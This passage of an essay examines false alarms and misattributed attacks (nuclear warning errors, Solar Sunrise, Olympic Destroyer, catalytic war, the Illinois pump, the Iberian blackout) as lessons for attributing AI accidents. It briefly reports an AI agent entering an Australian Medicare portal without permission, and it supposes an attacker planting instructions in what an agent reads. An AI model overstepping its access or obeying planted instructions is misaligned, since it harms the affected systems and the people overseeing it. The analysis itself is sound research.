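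| Date | False signal | What contradicted it | Time available | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Training data that simulated a large Soviet attack | Neither satellites nor radars saw any missiles | About six minutes until the satellite check | Commanders in the American warning network |
| 3 June 1980 | Missile counts produced by a failed computer chip | The counts made no sense, and the sensors saw no missiles | Minutes | Commanders in the American warning network |
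| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellite reports of five American missile launches | Five missiles made an implausible first strike; ground radar later saw nothing | Minutes before radar could have seen the missiles | Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who judged the warning false |
| 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile on Russian radar | Further tracking showed that it was not heading for Russia | Minutes, during a flight of about 20 | President Boris Yeltsin and his military chiefs |

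The alarm of 1979 began when a technician put a training tape into a live NORAD computer. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the system then sent the simulated attack through the nuclear command network. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made some officials sceptical from the start. Even so, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to President Jimmy Carter of a "tremendous danger", according to UPI (2019). A Soviet commander who saw American bombers preparing for take-off could not have known that a training tape was the cause.

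In June 1980 the error was apparent from the warning displays, which showed 2 incoming missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980*. Bomber crews were again manning their aircraft. During one of the alarms, a military assistant telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and woke him to report a Soviet attack. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980 and puts the reported number of missiles at 2,200. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates it to the alarm of November 1979 and says that Brzezinski was about to ring Carter when he learned that the warning was false.

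The Soviet alarm of 1983 came at a much worse moment. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and said they had taken it for a military plane. RFE/RL reports that Petrov's orders were to pass a warning up the chain of command, but he judged this one false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives as his reasons that he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage and that he did not trust the satellites. Ground radar supported him only some minutes later, so he had to decide using what he knew about the satellites' reliability and how an enemy would behave.

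The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* records the common view that he prevented a nuclear strike on the United States and its allies. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) examines whether the story is fact or fiction. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors could also have doubted the warning. Some specialists add that the Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, so its leaders would have had less need to fire on a warning alone. Others reply that leaders with only minutes to decide might have believed a confident report from the duty officer.

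The alarm of 1995 went furthest up the chain of command, although it came during the most relaxed period of the four. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) relates that officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in northwestern Russia detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. The scientists had notified neighbouring countries, but the launch still surprised the Russian leadership. Agreements on launch notification are supposed to prevent such lapses. The warning activated Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", which lets the president authorise a nuclear launch. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but casts doubt on that judgement. It also reports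 that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake and stood down. The alarm ended mostly because the Russians had more time to watch the same object.

### Sagan's argument and the reply

Scott Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that complex organisations will keep producing accidents of this kind, however hard they try to prevent them. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which concerns systems whose parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and where a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Backups do not necessarily make such a system safe, since each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Sagan adds that organisations learn poorly from close calls, because the people who know most about a mistake often have reasons to play it down.

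The American alarms fit this argument well. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as attack warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed in 1980, other digits replaced some of the zeros, and the safety check produced a false warning. UPI blamed "faulty message design" as well as the chip. After the first alarm, NORAD had made sure that training tapes could not run on its main system, but that did not prevent the chip failure from causing another alarm seven months later. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that he was disturbed by "complacency" about handling false alerts.

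The reply to Sagan is that the checks worked. Satellites and radars could have been wrong too, but they were independent of the training tape and so did not repeat its error. A system that is designed to handle false alarms and catches every one is arguably doing its job, and on this view the alarms are evidence that it is reliable.

Both sides can be right about 1979 and 1980, because Sagan's argument explains why false alarms keep arising, while the reply concerns how often one gets past every check. Their important disagreement is over whether all the checks could fail at once. Wright (2016) notes in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* that the tape's data had reached several command centres. Matching screens were therefore no evidence of an attack, and an officer who called another centre would have heard the same false report. Only the raw sensor reports could show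 whether the attack was real. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that Sagan wrote without documents that the government has since declassified, and that existing accounts of June 1980 differ in places.

### Why some errors led to force

Independent evidence is the clearest difference between the two groups, but it has to address the right question. In a missile attack, a second instrument can detect the missiles. If satellites detect no launches, there is probably no attack. The court that examined the Maine had a different problem, because everybody agreed that the ship had exploded and the dispute was about the cause.

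An AI accident would usually resemble the sinking of the Maine, in that the intrusion or damage would be real and only the intent behind it would be in doubt. Evidence of the cause, such as the records of the company that ran the agent, would serve as the check that radar gave NORAD. The Gulf of Tonkin incident suggests also giving that evidence to analysts who do not yet know what the first team concluded.

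Political tension made errors more dangerous but did not determine the outcome. It made the court more willing to suspect Spain, and officials in Washington more willing to believe that North Vietnam had attacked a second time, while calmer relations with Moscow helped officials doubt the training tape. But American officers identified the June 1980 alarm as false even though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had soured relations, and Petrov rejected his warning in one of the tensest months of the Cold War. Earlier that month, other Soviet officers had mistaken the airliner for a threat.

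What people hoped to find also affected how they responded. The officers who received the nuclear warnings had good reason to hope they were false, and looked for evidence that would cancel the alert. In 1898 many people had the opposite incentive. Newspapers immediately blamed Spain and offered rewards for the culprits, although Cox says that most political and military leaders did not think it plausible that Spain had destroyed the ship deliberately. According to Fahey, Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, attacked the suggestion of an accident as taking "the Spanish side". An accident would have reflected badly on both Sigsbee and the Navy's new steel ships. In 1964 officials asked for confirmation, but they accepted evidence that agreed with the first report without waiting for the review Herrick had suggested.

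The stakes may explain some of this. Retaliation is justified only if the probability of guilt exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the benefit of retaliating against a guilty state and *C* is the harm of retaliating against an innocent one. This threshold rises with *C*. If a mistaken nuclear strike does a thousand times as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold is 99.9%. The United States could attack Spain or bomb North Vietnam without risking its own destruction, so its leaders could act on much weaker evidence. Sanctions or a cyber counter-attack would also seem low-risk, so a government that blamed a rival for an AI accident might demand less proof before retaliating than the nuclear cases suggest.

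### The trouble with learning from near misses

The fact that all four false alarms were caught is poor evidence for whether the system was fairly safe or very dangerous. If each serious alarm had a 5% chance of leading to a nuclear launch, the chance of getting through all four would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the risk were 25% each time, the chance would still be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Differences between the alarms weaken the evidence further.

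The record of these alarms is also subject to survivorship bias. If one had led to a general nuclear war, there might be no historians left to compare it with the others, so the surviving record will look reassuring whether the checks were good or the officers were lucky.

Secrecy distorts the sample further. Governments have declassified some false alarms and presumably not others, so outsiders don't know how many there were or how close they came to war. Errors that led to the use of force are easier to find when a war makes them worth investigating, but even then the investigation can take decades. Hansen and Price's analysis came 78 years after the Maine sank, and Hanyok's article was released 41 years after the Gulf of Tonkin incident. A smaller reprisal for a misread accident might never receive that much attention, and the government that ordered it could keep believing it had punished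 the right state.

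## Solar Sunrise, Olympic Destroyer and wars provoked by third parties

In February 1998, American officials suspected that Iraq was breaking into their military networks. Coincidence had misled them, and the intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and an older one in Israel. Twenty years later, malware that disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained evidence forged to make investigators blame North Korea. Britain and the United States eventually blamed Russia. No government retaliated against the wrong country in either case.

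### Solar Sunrise

At the start of February 1998, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had closed suspected weapons sites to United Nations inspectors. On the first Monday of the month, analysts at an Air Force monitoring centre in Texas noticed a pattern of break-ins that seemed to come from Harvard University. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, the intruders were using a known software flaw that military administrators should have patched in December. Michael Vatis, who led the FBI's new centre for protecting infrastructure, later told a Senate subcommittee that they had entered at least 200 unclassified military computers (Vatis (1999), in *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment*).

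Investigators found that some of the connections passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to the National Security Archive, this and the timing made officials ask whether Iraq was attacking them. The computers held no secrets, but the military needed them for logistics and accounting, and so for moving troops. Officials had also practised for an attack by a hostile state eight months earlier. Kalat's *Nervous System* recounts that National Security Agency staff played hackers from Iran, North Korea and Cuba in that exercise. Early in the search, John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, warned President Bill Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq.

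A later military briefing, the Department of Defense's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, lists the explanations officials had considered. The worst case was a strategic attack coordinated with events in the Gulf. Terrorists or criminals were possible, but no intelligence supported this. Hackers were the most likely culprits, because the intrusions had some of the characteristics of hacker games and had done no damage. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) reports a similar account from Hamre in March 1998. He said that after about a week officials thought the intruders were probably hackers, but the foreign connection kept them from being sure. More than two weeks into the case, the FBI's *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION* (1998) still described "major concerns" at the Defense Department over the scale and timing of the break-ins.

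Other accounts make the suspicion of Iraq sound much firmer. According to a press report carried by the mailing list Information Security News, Hamre and other top officials were "convinced" that they were facing a state-sponsored Iraqi effort to disrupt the deployment. Vatis says only that "many" believed Iraq was responsible. Hamre's own version deserves some weight because he gave it within weeks, but the culprits had already confessed by then, which made it easy to remember having doubted. At least one expert seems to have been sceptical at the time. Kalat writes that an NSA hacker who had taken part in the exercise, and had planned a similar attack himself, found the real intrusions meandering and almost pointless, and thought that if Iraq was behind them, it had done poor work.

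Investigators took about three weeks to find out who was responsible. The Air Force notified the FBI on 3 February, according to a memorandum by the bureau's director (Freeh (1998), in *Items proposed for dissemination to the NSC*). Investigators sought nine court orders, because American law required one for each step beyond the nearest internet provider. Meanwhile, they quietly kept the intruders out of new systems and let them download worthless files. On 25 February, agents searched two homes in California, where two 16-year-olds confessed in front of their parents and told the agents about their Israeli mentor, Ehud Tenenbaum. Israeli police arrested him on 18 March.

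During those weeks the Pentagon mostly took steps that made sense whoever was responsible. It patched vulnerable systems, installed intrusion detectors and put staff on 24-hour shifts. The FBI ran the case as a criminal investigation, which left other responses possible. Vatis defended this approach in *National Infrastructure Protection* in June 1998, arguing that usually nobody can tell at the outset whether an intrusion is vandalism, crime, espionage or a strategic attack. He concluded that law enforcement should normally respond first, and the military can take over if the facts require it.

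The approach was easier to follow because the teenagers broke nothing important. If they had accidentally crashed a logistics system while the Marines were on their way, Clinton might have found it hard to wait 22 days. According to the military briefing, better detection and high visibility increase the pressure to respond quickly.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware disabled computer systems at the Pyeongchang Winter Games shortly before the opening ceremony. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) includes display monitors among the affected systems. The malware, which researchers called Olympic Destroyer, also hit the French IT company Atos and two ski resort hotels, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*.

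Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reports that some people suspected hackers linked to Russia, whose athletes were banned for state-sponsored doping, while others attributed the malware to China or North Korea. Parts of the code resembled the work of several known groups. By 14 February, Recorded Future (2018), a threat intelligence company, had concluded that these resemblances offered many leads but no firm attribution, and that the odd mixture might be a false flag, planted to incriminate someone else.

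The best clue seemed to be a Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's software tools write into most programs they build. It lists which tools the programmer used and how many components each one produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The match suggested that the same people had built both programs in the same environment.

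*The devil's in the Rich header*, a Securelist article from the security company Kaspersky, explains how the company's analysts tested this. They compared the parts list with the program it was attached to. According to the list, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's toolkit. But the program referred to a software library that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code was the kind that only the 2010 version produces. The list should therefore have included the 2010 tools. The analysts concluded that somebody had copied the list from a Lazarus file and pasted it in.

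They also found another copy of the wiper with a record that looked genuine. It was apparently built shortly after the attack on the hotels, and the attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge the record. The malware's password did not fit North Korea's habits either. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) notes that the North Korean attacks had always used passwords of more than 30 characters to protect the malware's operations, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123".

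Kaspersky's analysts had noticed the match on 13 February, four days after the attack, but thought it "too good to be true" and blamed nobody. They published their proof of the forgery on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. Other researchers might have doubted the findings because Kaspersky is a Russian company and Russia was a leading suspect, but they could check them by repeating the comparison on the same file.

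Clearing North Korea took much less time than formally accusing Russia. According to references collected in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, the British government blamed Russia on 19 October 2020, more than two years and eight months after the attack. The United States also indicted Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Intelligence agencies may have identified Russia much earlier, since governments often wait before publishing what they know.

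The people who suspected Russia because of the doping ban were therefore right, even though similarities in the code misled other investigators. But this is a poor reason to trust motive over forensics, because in 1998 officials wrongly suspected Iraq because of its quarrel with the United States.

The forgers' motive is less certain than their actions. Recorded Future's explanation is that they wanted to dilute the evidence and confuse researchers. This fits the mixture of false trails better than an attempt to start a war, for which they would presumably have planted one consistent trail. Axios nevertheless warned that a mistaken American accusation against North Korea could have led to sanctions or even war. Whatever the motive, North Korea was the kind of scapegoat that Baliga and colleagues' model predicts, because it had a record of attacks attributed to it.

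### Turla and the Iranian servers

Forged evidence can contradict itself, but an intruder who takes over another group's equipment leaves real traces. In 2019 the British and American governments reported in a joint advisory that Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence, had broken into Iranian hackers' infrastructure and used it, along with their tools, for its own spying. The Iranians apparently did not know.

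A victim who traced such an operation would have found tools and servers that Iranian operators really used. The comparison that exposed Olympic Destroyer would not have helped, because nobody had altered a file to make it look Iranian. Investigators would have needed to notice that a second group was giving the orders, for example by watching the Iranian servers. Few victims can do that, and a government that can may be reluctant to reveal that it can. Turla's purpose was espionage, and confusing the victim was at most a useful side effect.

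### Catalytic war

Strategists in the early Cold War worried that a third party might use such confusion to start a war between other states. This was called catalytic war because the third party, like a catalyst in a chemical reaction, would hope to set off the war and come out of it unchanged. The American nuclear theorist Herman Kahn was among those who discussed the idea. The main fear, according to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear exchange, but no such war ever happened.

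Many people thought the plot would not work. A small power would have needed a nuclear weapon and a way to make its use look like a superpower's attack. It could have delivered only a few bombs, and the victim's officers might have doubted, as Petrov did in 1983, that a real first strike would be so small.

The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" differently from Kahn. In his classification of nuclear strategies, a state with a catalytic posture threatens to reveal or use its nuclear weapons so that a powerful patron, usually the United States, will step in to help it. South Africa under apartheid is one of his examples. Such a state wants its patron to know who is making the threat, whereas a provoker in Kahn's sense needs its victim to be wrong about who acted.

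Rulers have also tried to draw their rivals into wars without deceiving anyone about an attack. Catherine the Great told her secretary in 1791 that she wanted Austria and Prussia involved in French affairs so that she would have her hands free. Diplomacy can serve that purpose, and it is much less dangerous than a staged attack if the other side finds out.

James Johnson, a scholar of international relations, has revived the older idea. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) he argues that a third party no longer needs a bomb to set off a nuclear confrontation, because it can work on the information that leaders use to decide. His article for the Modern War Institute gives three reasons why this has become easier:

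- Command systems now collect so much data that officials may be unable to check where it came from. Under that strain they tend to judge quickly and see what they expect to see.
- Militaries are automating more of their warning and command systems, which gives intruders more ways in and may encourage operators to trust a machine's mistaken output.
- AI makes it cheap to fabricate convincing recordings and images, and to spread them faster than anyone can refute them.

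In one of Johnson's fictional scenarios, a state hires hackers to make a fake video of another country's commanders planning a surprise attack on their rival. The hackers leak it into the rival's AI-assisted intelligence system. The rival believes the video and strikes first. The other country sees the strike as unprovoked and hits back before it loses the means to do so. Johnson also imagines a "double-sided" attack, in which the third party strikes both states and each blames the other.

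His real examples are less dramatic. In 2016 a news site falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and the Israeli defence ministry then said the story was false. The minister acted on a lie before checking it, but he only wrote a message, and a denial settled the matter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) summarises an argument by Polina Sinovets that Moscow's disinformation about a "dirty bomb" in October 2022 risked a war between NATO and Russia. If she is right, the episode shows that disinformation can be dangerous between nuclear powers, but Russia was a party to that confrontation, not an outsider provoking two others.

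Johnson accepts that his scenarios could end differently. Other AI systems might detect the forgery, or the accused state might reassure its rival through a private channel. The strongest part of his argument is that a fake video is far easier to obtain than a nuclear weapon. His argument that leaders would start a war over such a video is weaker.

Like Acton, Johnson warns in another article, *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), that a third party can also set off such a crisis by accident, if its disguised intrusion into a nuclear command system looks like the start of an attack.

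### What a provoker needs

A third party trying to provoke a war needs a suspect the victim will readily blame, a moment tense enough for the victim to assume the worst, and a response that comes before investigators find the truth. The table shows whether the intrusions of 1998 and 2018 and the false report of 2016 met these conditions. Nobody is known to have intended a war in any of these cases.

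| Case | Believable culprit | Tense moment | Fast response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | American forces were preparing for strikes on Iraq | No: the FBI investigated for 22 days before it had confessions |
| False report of an Israeli threat, 2016 | Israel | The war in Syria | Yes, but only a public warning |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea | The Games were about to open in South Korea | No: researchers suspected a false flag within days |

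The first two conditions are fairly common. A state with enemies always has a suspect, and a provoker can wait for a crisis. Speed is harder to arrange because it depends on the victim. A chapter from about 2013 by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, estimates that if a cyberattack on the United States appeared to come from Iran and the technical evidence was unclear, identifying the culprit to policymakers' satisfaction could take weeks or months. Solar Sunrise and Olympic Destroyer fit that estimate. The plot could fail in that time if the victim's government is willing to wait.

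The same chapter explains why the forgery is difficult. The provoker must know the framed state's methods as well as the victim's intelligence agencies do. If it imitates those methods too closely, the attack looks suspicious, especially when the framed state otherwise seems to want to avoid a fight. The chapter suggests several possible impostors: an enemy of Iran, a state that wants to distract Washington from a crisis elsewhere, or a faction inside Iran that hopes to wreck a compromise. The last would be particularly difficult for investigators, because the attack really would have come from Iran.

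Exposure is the other deterrent. Let *q* be the probability that the victim strikes the framed state, *W* the provoker's gain if it does, *r* the probability that somebody exposes the provoker, and *D* the damage that exposure would do to it. Ignoring the cost of preparing the plot, a provoker gains on average only if

*qW* > *rD*, which rearranges to *W*/*D* > *r*/*q*.

With invented values of 5% for *q* and 50% for *r*, a third party would have to gain more than ten times as much from the war as it would lose from exposure. Few states could expect that, because exposure might turn both intended enemies against them. If a crisis made the victim hasty enough to raise *q* to 25%, a gain of more than twice the loss would be enough. Johnson in effect argues that AI is raising *q* and lowering *r*. Faster and better forensics would raise *r* again, and a victim that made a habit of waiting would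 lower *q*.

An attacker who only wants to avoid blame has a much easier task, because creating doubt is enough. It doesn't matter which innocent party the victim suspects, or whether the victim suspects anyone in particular. This probably explains why the known digital false flags look like attempts at concealment.

Such plots may be less rare than they appear, however. The Cato Institute's chapter reported that no serious cyberattack had, at the time, turned out to be a false flag, but Olympic Destroyer provided a counterexample within five years. A successful deception would still be recorded as an ordinary attack by the state that was blamed. The absence of a catalytic nuclear war is much firmer evidence, since nobody could have overlooked one, but it is weak evidence about smaller plots that ended in sanctions or a quiet counter-attack.

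### Whether an accident would serve as well

A third state could exploit an AI accident it did not cause. Suppose an American company's AI agent disrupts a port in a country that is in a dispute with the United States. A third state could then release a forged recording of American officials ordering the disruption. Because the damage would be real and the traces would lead to an American company, the third state would have to fake only the order, without breaking into any systems or imitating anyone's malware.

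In other ways an accident would be less useful to a provoker than a staged attack. The provoker could not choose when it happened or whom it hurt, and serious accidents may seldom coincide with a crisis. The provoker would also have to learn of the accident before its cause became known, and outsiders may know no more than the victim does. For almost three months nobody in Australia knew that an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal, so a third party could have exploited the incident in public only if it had discovered the breach itself. Once the company disclosed the breach, its records might have disproved a false account. A provoker who stages an attack can choose the time and target, and there is no company to explain what happened.

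A more ambitious provoker might try to cause the misbehaviour by tampering with what somebody else's agent reads. That would be an attack, though the company running the agent might believe it was an accident. Like the Iranian servers that Turla used, the agent would be real evidence that pointed to the wrong party. The company's own logs would show that its system had done the damage, and a suspicious government might treat this as a confession. The logs might also contain the planted instruction, so the victim would have good reason to ask for all of them and not only the part that identified the agent.

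An accident can produce the same misunderstanding without anyone planning it, much as the teenagers of 1998 came to look like Iraqis. They hid their location by connecting through an indirect route, in a month when US officials were thinking about Iraq, and there is no sign that they wanted anyone to suspect Iraq. They forged nothing, so there was no mismatched record that could have cleared Iraq. Investigators had to trace the connections to a house in California, and until then the best evidence in Iraq's favour was that the intruders had done nothing useful to an enemy.

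## Internal failures blamed on foreign hackers, from Illinois 2011 to Iberia 2025

The teenagers of Solar Sunrise really had broken into military computers, but people have also suspected foreign hackers when nobody had broken into anything. This happened after a water pump failed in Illinois in 2011, after an employee in Vermont checked his email in 2016, and after the power went out across Spain and Portugal in 2025. Those who raised the alarm in these cases seem to have been honestly mistaken or merely cautious. An organisation can also gain by blaming outsiders for its own failure, as the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) arguably did in 2017.

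### A pump in Illinois

On 8 November 2011 an employee of the Curran-Gardner water district, near Springfield, noticed a problem with the software that controls its equipment remotely. According to Control Global's *Illinois Water Hack Causes Confusion* (2011), a repair company searched the software's logs and concluded that somebody had hacked in from a Russian internet address. The login dated from June, five months before a pump failed, and carried the username of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system.

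The district told a state agency. On 10 November the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center circulated a note titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", alleging that an intruder in Russia had switched the system on and off until the pump burned out. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that Joe Weiss, who ran a control-system security company, summarised the note on his blog and criticised federal agencies for not warning other utilities. Reporters then described the failure as possibly the first successful cyberattack on American infrastructure.

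ICS-CERT, the federal team responsible for industrial control systems, did not learn of the note until 16 November. It sent investigators to the plant and worked with the FBI. A week later, ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) stated that the team and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion and no malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia.

Mimlitz had been on holiday in Russia with his family when someone from the water district called his mobile phone and asked him to check some data. He logged in without mentioning where he was. The state's investigators had his name but assumed that a hacker had stolen his password. He told the Associated Press (2011) that a "quick and simple phone call" would have settled the matter. Chicagoist's *Illinois Water Facility Hacking Story Debunked* (2011), relaying an account in Wired, reports that the pump had worn out.

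The repair company had started from a broken pump and searched back through the logs for anything odd. Five months of logs will usually contain something odd, and a Russian address was memorable enough that a coincidence could be mistaken for the cause. Even a real break-in in June would have been weak evidence of what broke the pump in November. The correction also spread slowly. On 5 December, four days after the Associated Press had published Mimlitz's explanation, Control Global was still asking whether the district had been the victim of a foreign attack.

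Weiss's complaint about missing warnings was reasonable in principle, because hackers do attack water systems. Lyngaas's *Why US water systems are vulnerable to foreign cyberattacks* describes one such campaign, which affected systems in a dozen states and in some cases led to flooding and drops in pressure. An early warning can help other utilities even if it later proves wrong, provided its readers know nobody has checked it. The Illinois centre had meant its note as raw, inconclusive reporting, but newspaper readers had no way of knowing that.

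### A laptop in Vermont

On Thursday 29 December 2016 the Obama administration announced sanctions against Russia for interfering in that year's presidential election. The same day, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI gave companies a list of internet addresses and other clues linked to the Russian hackers, whose operation they called Grizzly Steppe. Burlington Electric, a city-owned utility in Vermont, loaded the list into its scanning software. When an employee opened his Yahoo email on Friday, the software raised an alert. The utility took his laptop off the network and told federal authorities.

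That evening the Washington Post, citing anonymous officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. The utility could have told the newspaper that the laptop had no connection to the systems that control the grid. Its general manager, Neale Lunderville, said the Post first tried to reach the company ten minutes after publishing. The Post disputed this, but an archived copy of the article's first version mentioned no attempt to contact anyone, according to Connecticut Public's *Botched Washington Post Report Launches Burlington Electric Into National Spotlight* (2017).

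Within about two hours, Vermont's governor and one of its senators had condemned the hack. The governor, Peter Shumlin, called Vladimir Putin "one of the world's leading thugs" and accused him of trying to hack the grid, according to MPR News' *U.S. officials say Russia hacked a Vermont utility* (2016). The Post did not correct the story until an hour after local officials had contradicted it.

Burlington Electric first said that it had found the malware on the laptop, then said only that it had detected suspicious internet traffic. Investigators found a kit called Neutrino, which ordinary criminals use to spread malware, but it did not appear to be connected to Grizzly Steppe. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, at least 30% of the addresses on the government's list belonged to widely used services, including servers run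 by Yahoo and Amazon. The list included a warning that some of the traffic might be legitimate.

An alert from such a list can be weak evidence of a Russian operation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 3,000 utilities use the list and Russian hackers have targeted 30 of them. The list triggers alerts at 90% of those 30, and also at half of the other 2,970, because someone there opened a popular website. That makes 27 true alerts and 1,485 false ones, so the chance that any one alert reflects a Russian operation is less than 2%.

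Burlington's technicians had acted sensibly without knowing who was responsible. Lunderville told Hackett (2017), in *Hear the ‘Hacked’ Vermont Utility Manager In His Own Words*, that it made no difference to a utility whether a threat came from "Moscow or Manhattan". But politicians cared a great deal about the source. If Washington had not already announced its sanctions, a report that Russia was inside the power grid would have been a strong argument for them.

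### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Some local politicians speculated about a cyberattack, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. The next day José Luis Calama, a judge at Spain's National Court (Audiencia Nacional), opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. He wrote that the grid had lost 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, equal to 60% of consumption at the time. The cause was unknown, he wrote, and cyberterrorism was one possibility (Audiencia Nacional, 2025).

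The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, announced the same day that it had found no intrusion at its control centre, but stressed that this finding was preliminary (Clark and Weise, *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout*, 2025). Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister, said that the government had to make its own analysis, and two national cybersecurity bodies began examining the computer records of Red Eléctrica and private operators (La Moncloa, *Electricity crisis*, 2025). This was prudent, since the operator could hardly be neutral about its own systems. No leading official appears to have accused a particular country.

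The government's inquiry found no unauthorised access or malware, and the cybersecurity weaknesses it did find had nothing to do with the blackout, according to Gobierno de España's *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*. Calama closed his case in January 2026 and ruled out computer terrorism "absolutely", according to El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025*.

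The technical explanation took longest to arrive. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, presented its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) on 20 March 2026. The report describes the first blackout in Europe that began with excessive voltage. Voltage tends to rise when transmission lines carry less electricity. Operators hold it down partly by having equipment absorb reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in the grid without doing useful work.

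That morning the voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30, and power had begun to oscillate across the grid. Operators damped the oscillations successfully, but their measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. Three weaknesses then made it hard to bring down again:

- Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage changed.
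- Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much as the rules required.
- Staff had to connect shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 they had connected about 58% of the available capacity, and there was no time to add the rest.

Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, against 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected to protect themselves. At 12:32:57 plants in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Another 727 megawatts followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across five provinces a second later. Each loss removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and disconnected more plants. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had shut off too. Automatic defences cut off customers to reduce demand, but that could not stop a failure caused by overvoltage.

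Power plants in several provinces had shut down within seconds of one another in response to the same rise in voltage. That timing could easily suggest a coordinated attack. An AI developer's update that reached many customers at once could produce a similar pattern.

Officials could rule out an intrusion at the control centre in a day, but needed almost eleven months to explain the blackout fully. A government under pressure to retaliate may therefore learn that the evidence for an attack is poor, long before engineers can explain the failure.

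The explanation did not settle who was at fault. The European panel assigned no liability. Red Eléctrica (2026) insists that it "did not fail". The CNMC (2026), Spain's energy and competition regulator, has opened proceedings against several companies for possible rule breaches, but states that the alleged breaches do not by themselves make those companies responsible for the blackout. Red Eléctrica and the other companies would have avoided much of this dispute if a foreign saboteur had caused the blackout.

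### The attack on the FCC that never happened

In 2017 the FCC, the American communications regulator, was preparing to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. At 11:01 p.m. on 7 May the comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to object on the agency's website. Within half an hour a surge of traffic had disrupted the site. The next day David Bray, the agency's chief information officer, blamed "deliberate attempts by external actors" to overwhelm it. An attack of this kind, in which many machines flood a site with requests, is called a distributed denial-of-service attack.

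Bray said he was 99.9% confident, according to FedScoop's *FCC’s IG, Pai slam ex-CIO Bray for ‘inaccurate information’*. Security experts doubted the claim within days, and campaigners asked the agency to let an independent expert examine its logs. In August 2018 the agency's inspector general reported that there had been no such attack, and that Oliver's viewers and flaws in the site's design had probably caused the disruption. According to the Benton Institute's *Report on Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service Attacks*, the inspector general also found that Bray's conclusion had not rested on substantive analysis and contradicted the agency's own expert on the comment system, and that managers had known Oliver might cover the subject but had not told the computer staff.

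The agency had never treated the event internally as a security incident or referred it to the federal cyber response team, although the rules required a referral. This would be strange behaviour from managers who were sure that hackers had attacked them. Investigators could test other claims of an attack by asking whether the organisation has changed its passwords, kept the evidence and called for help.

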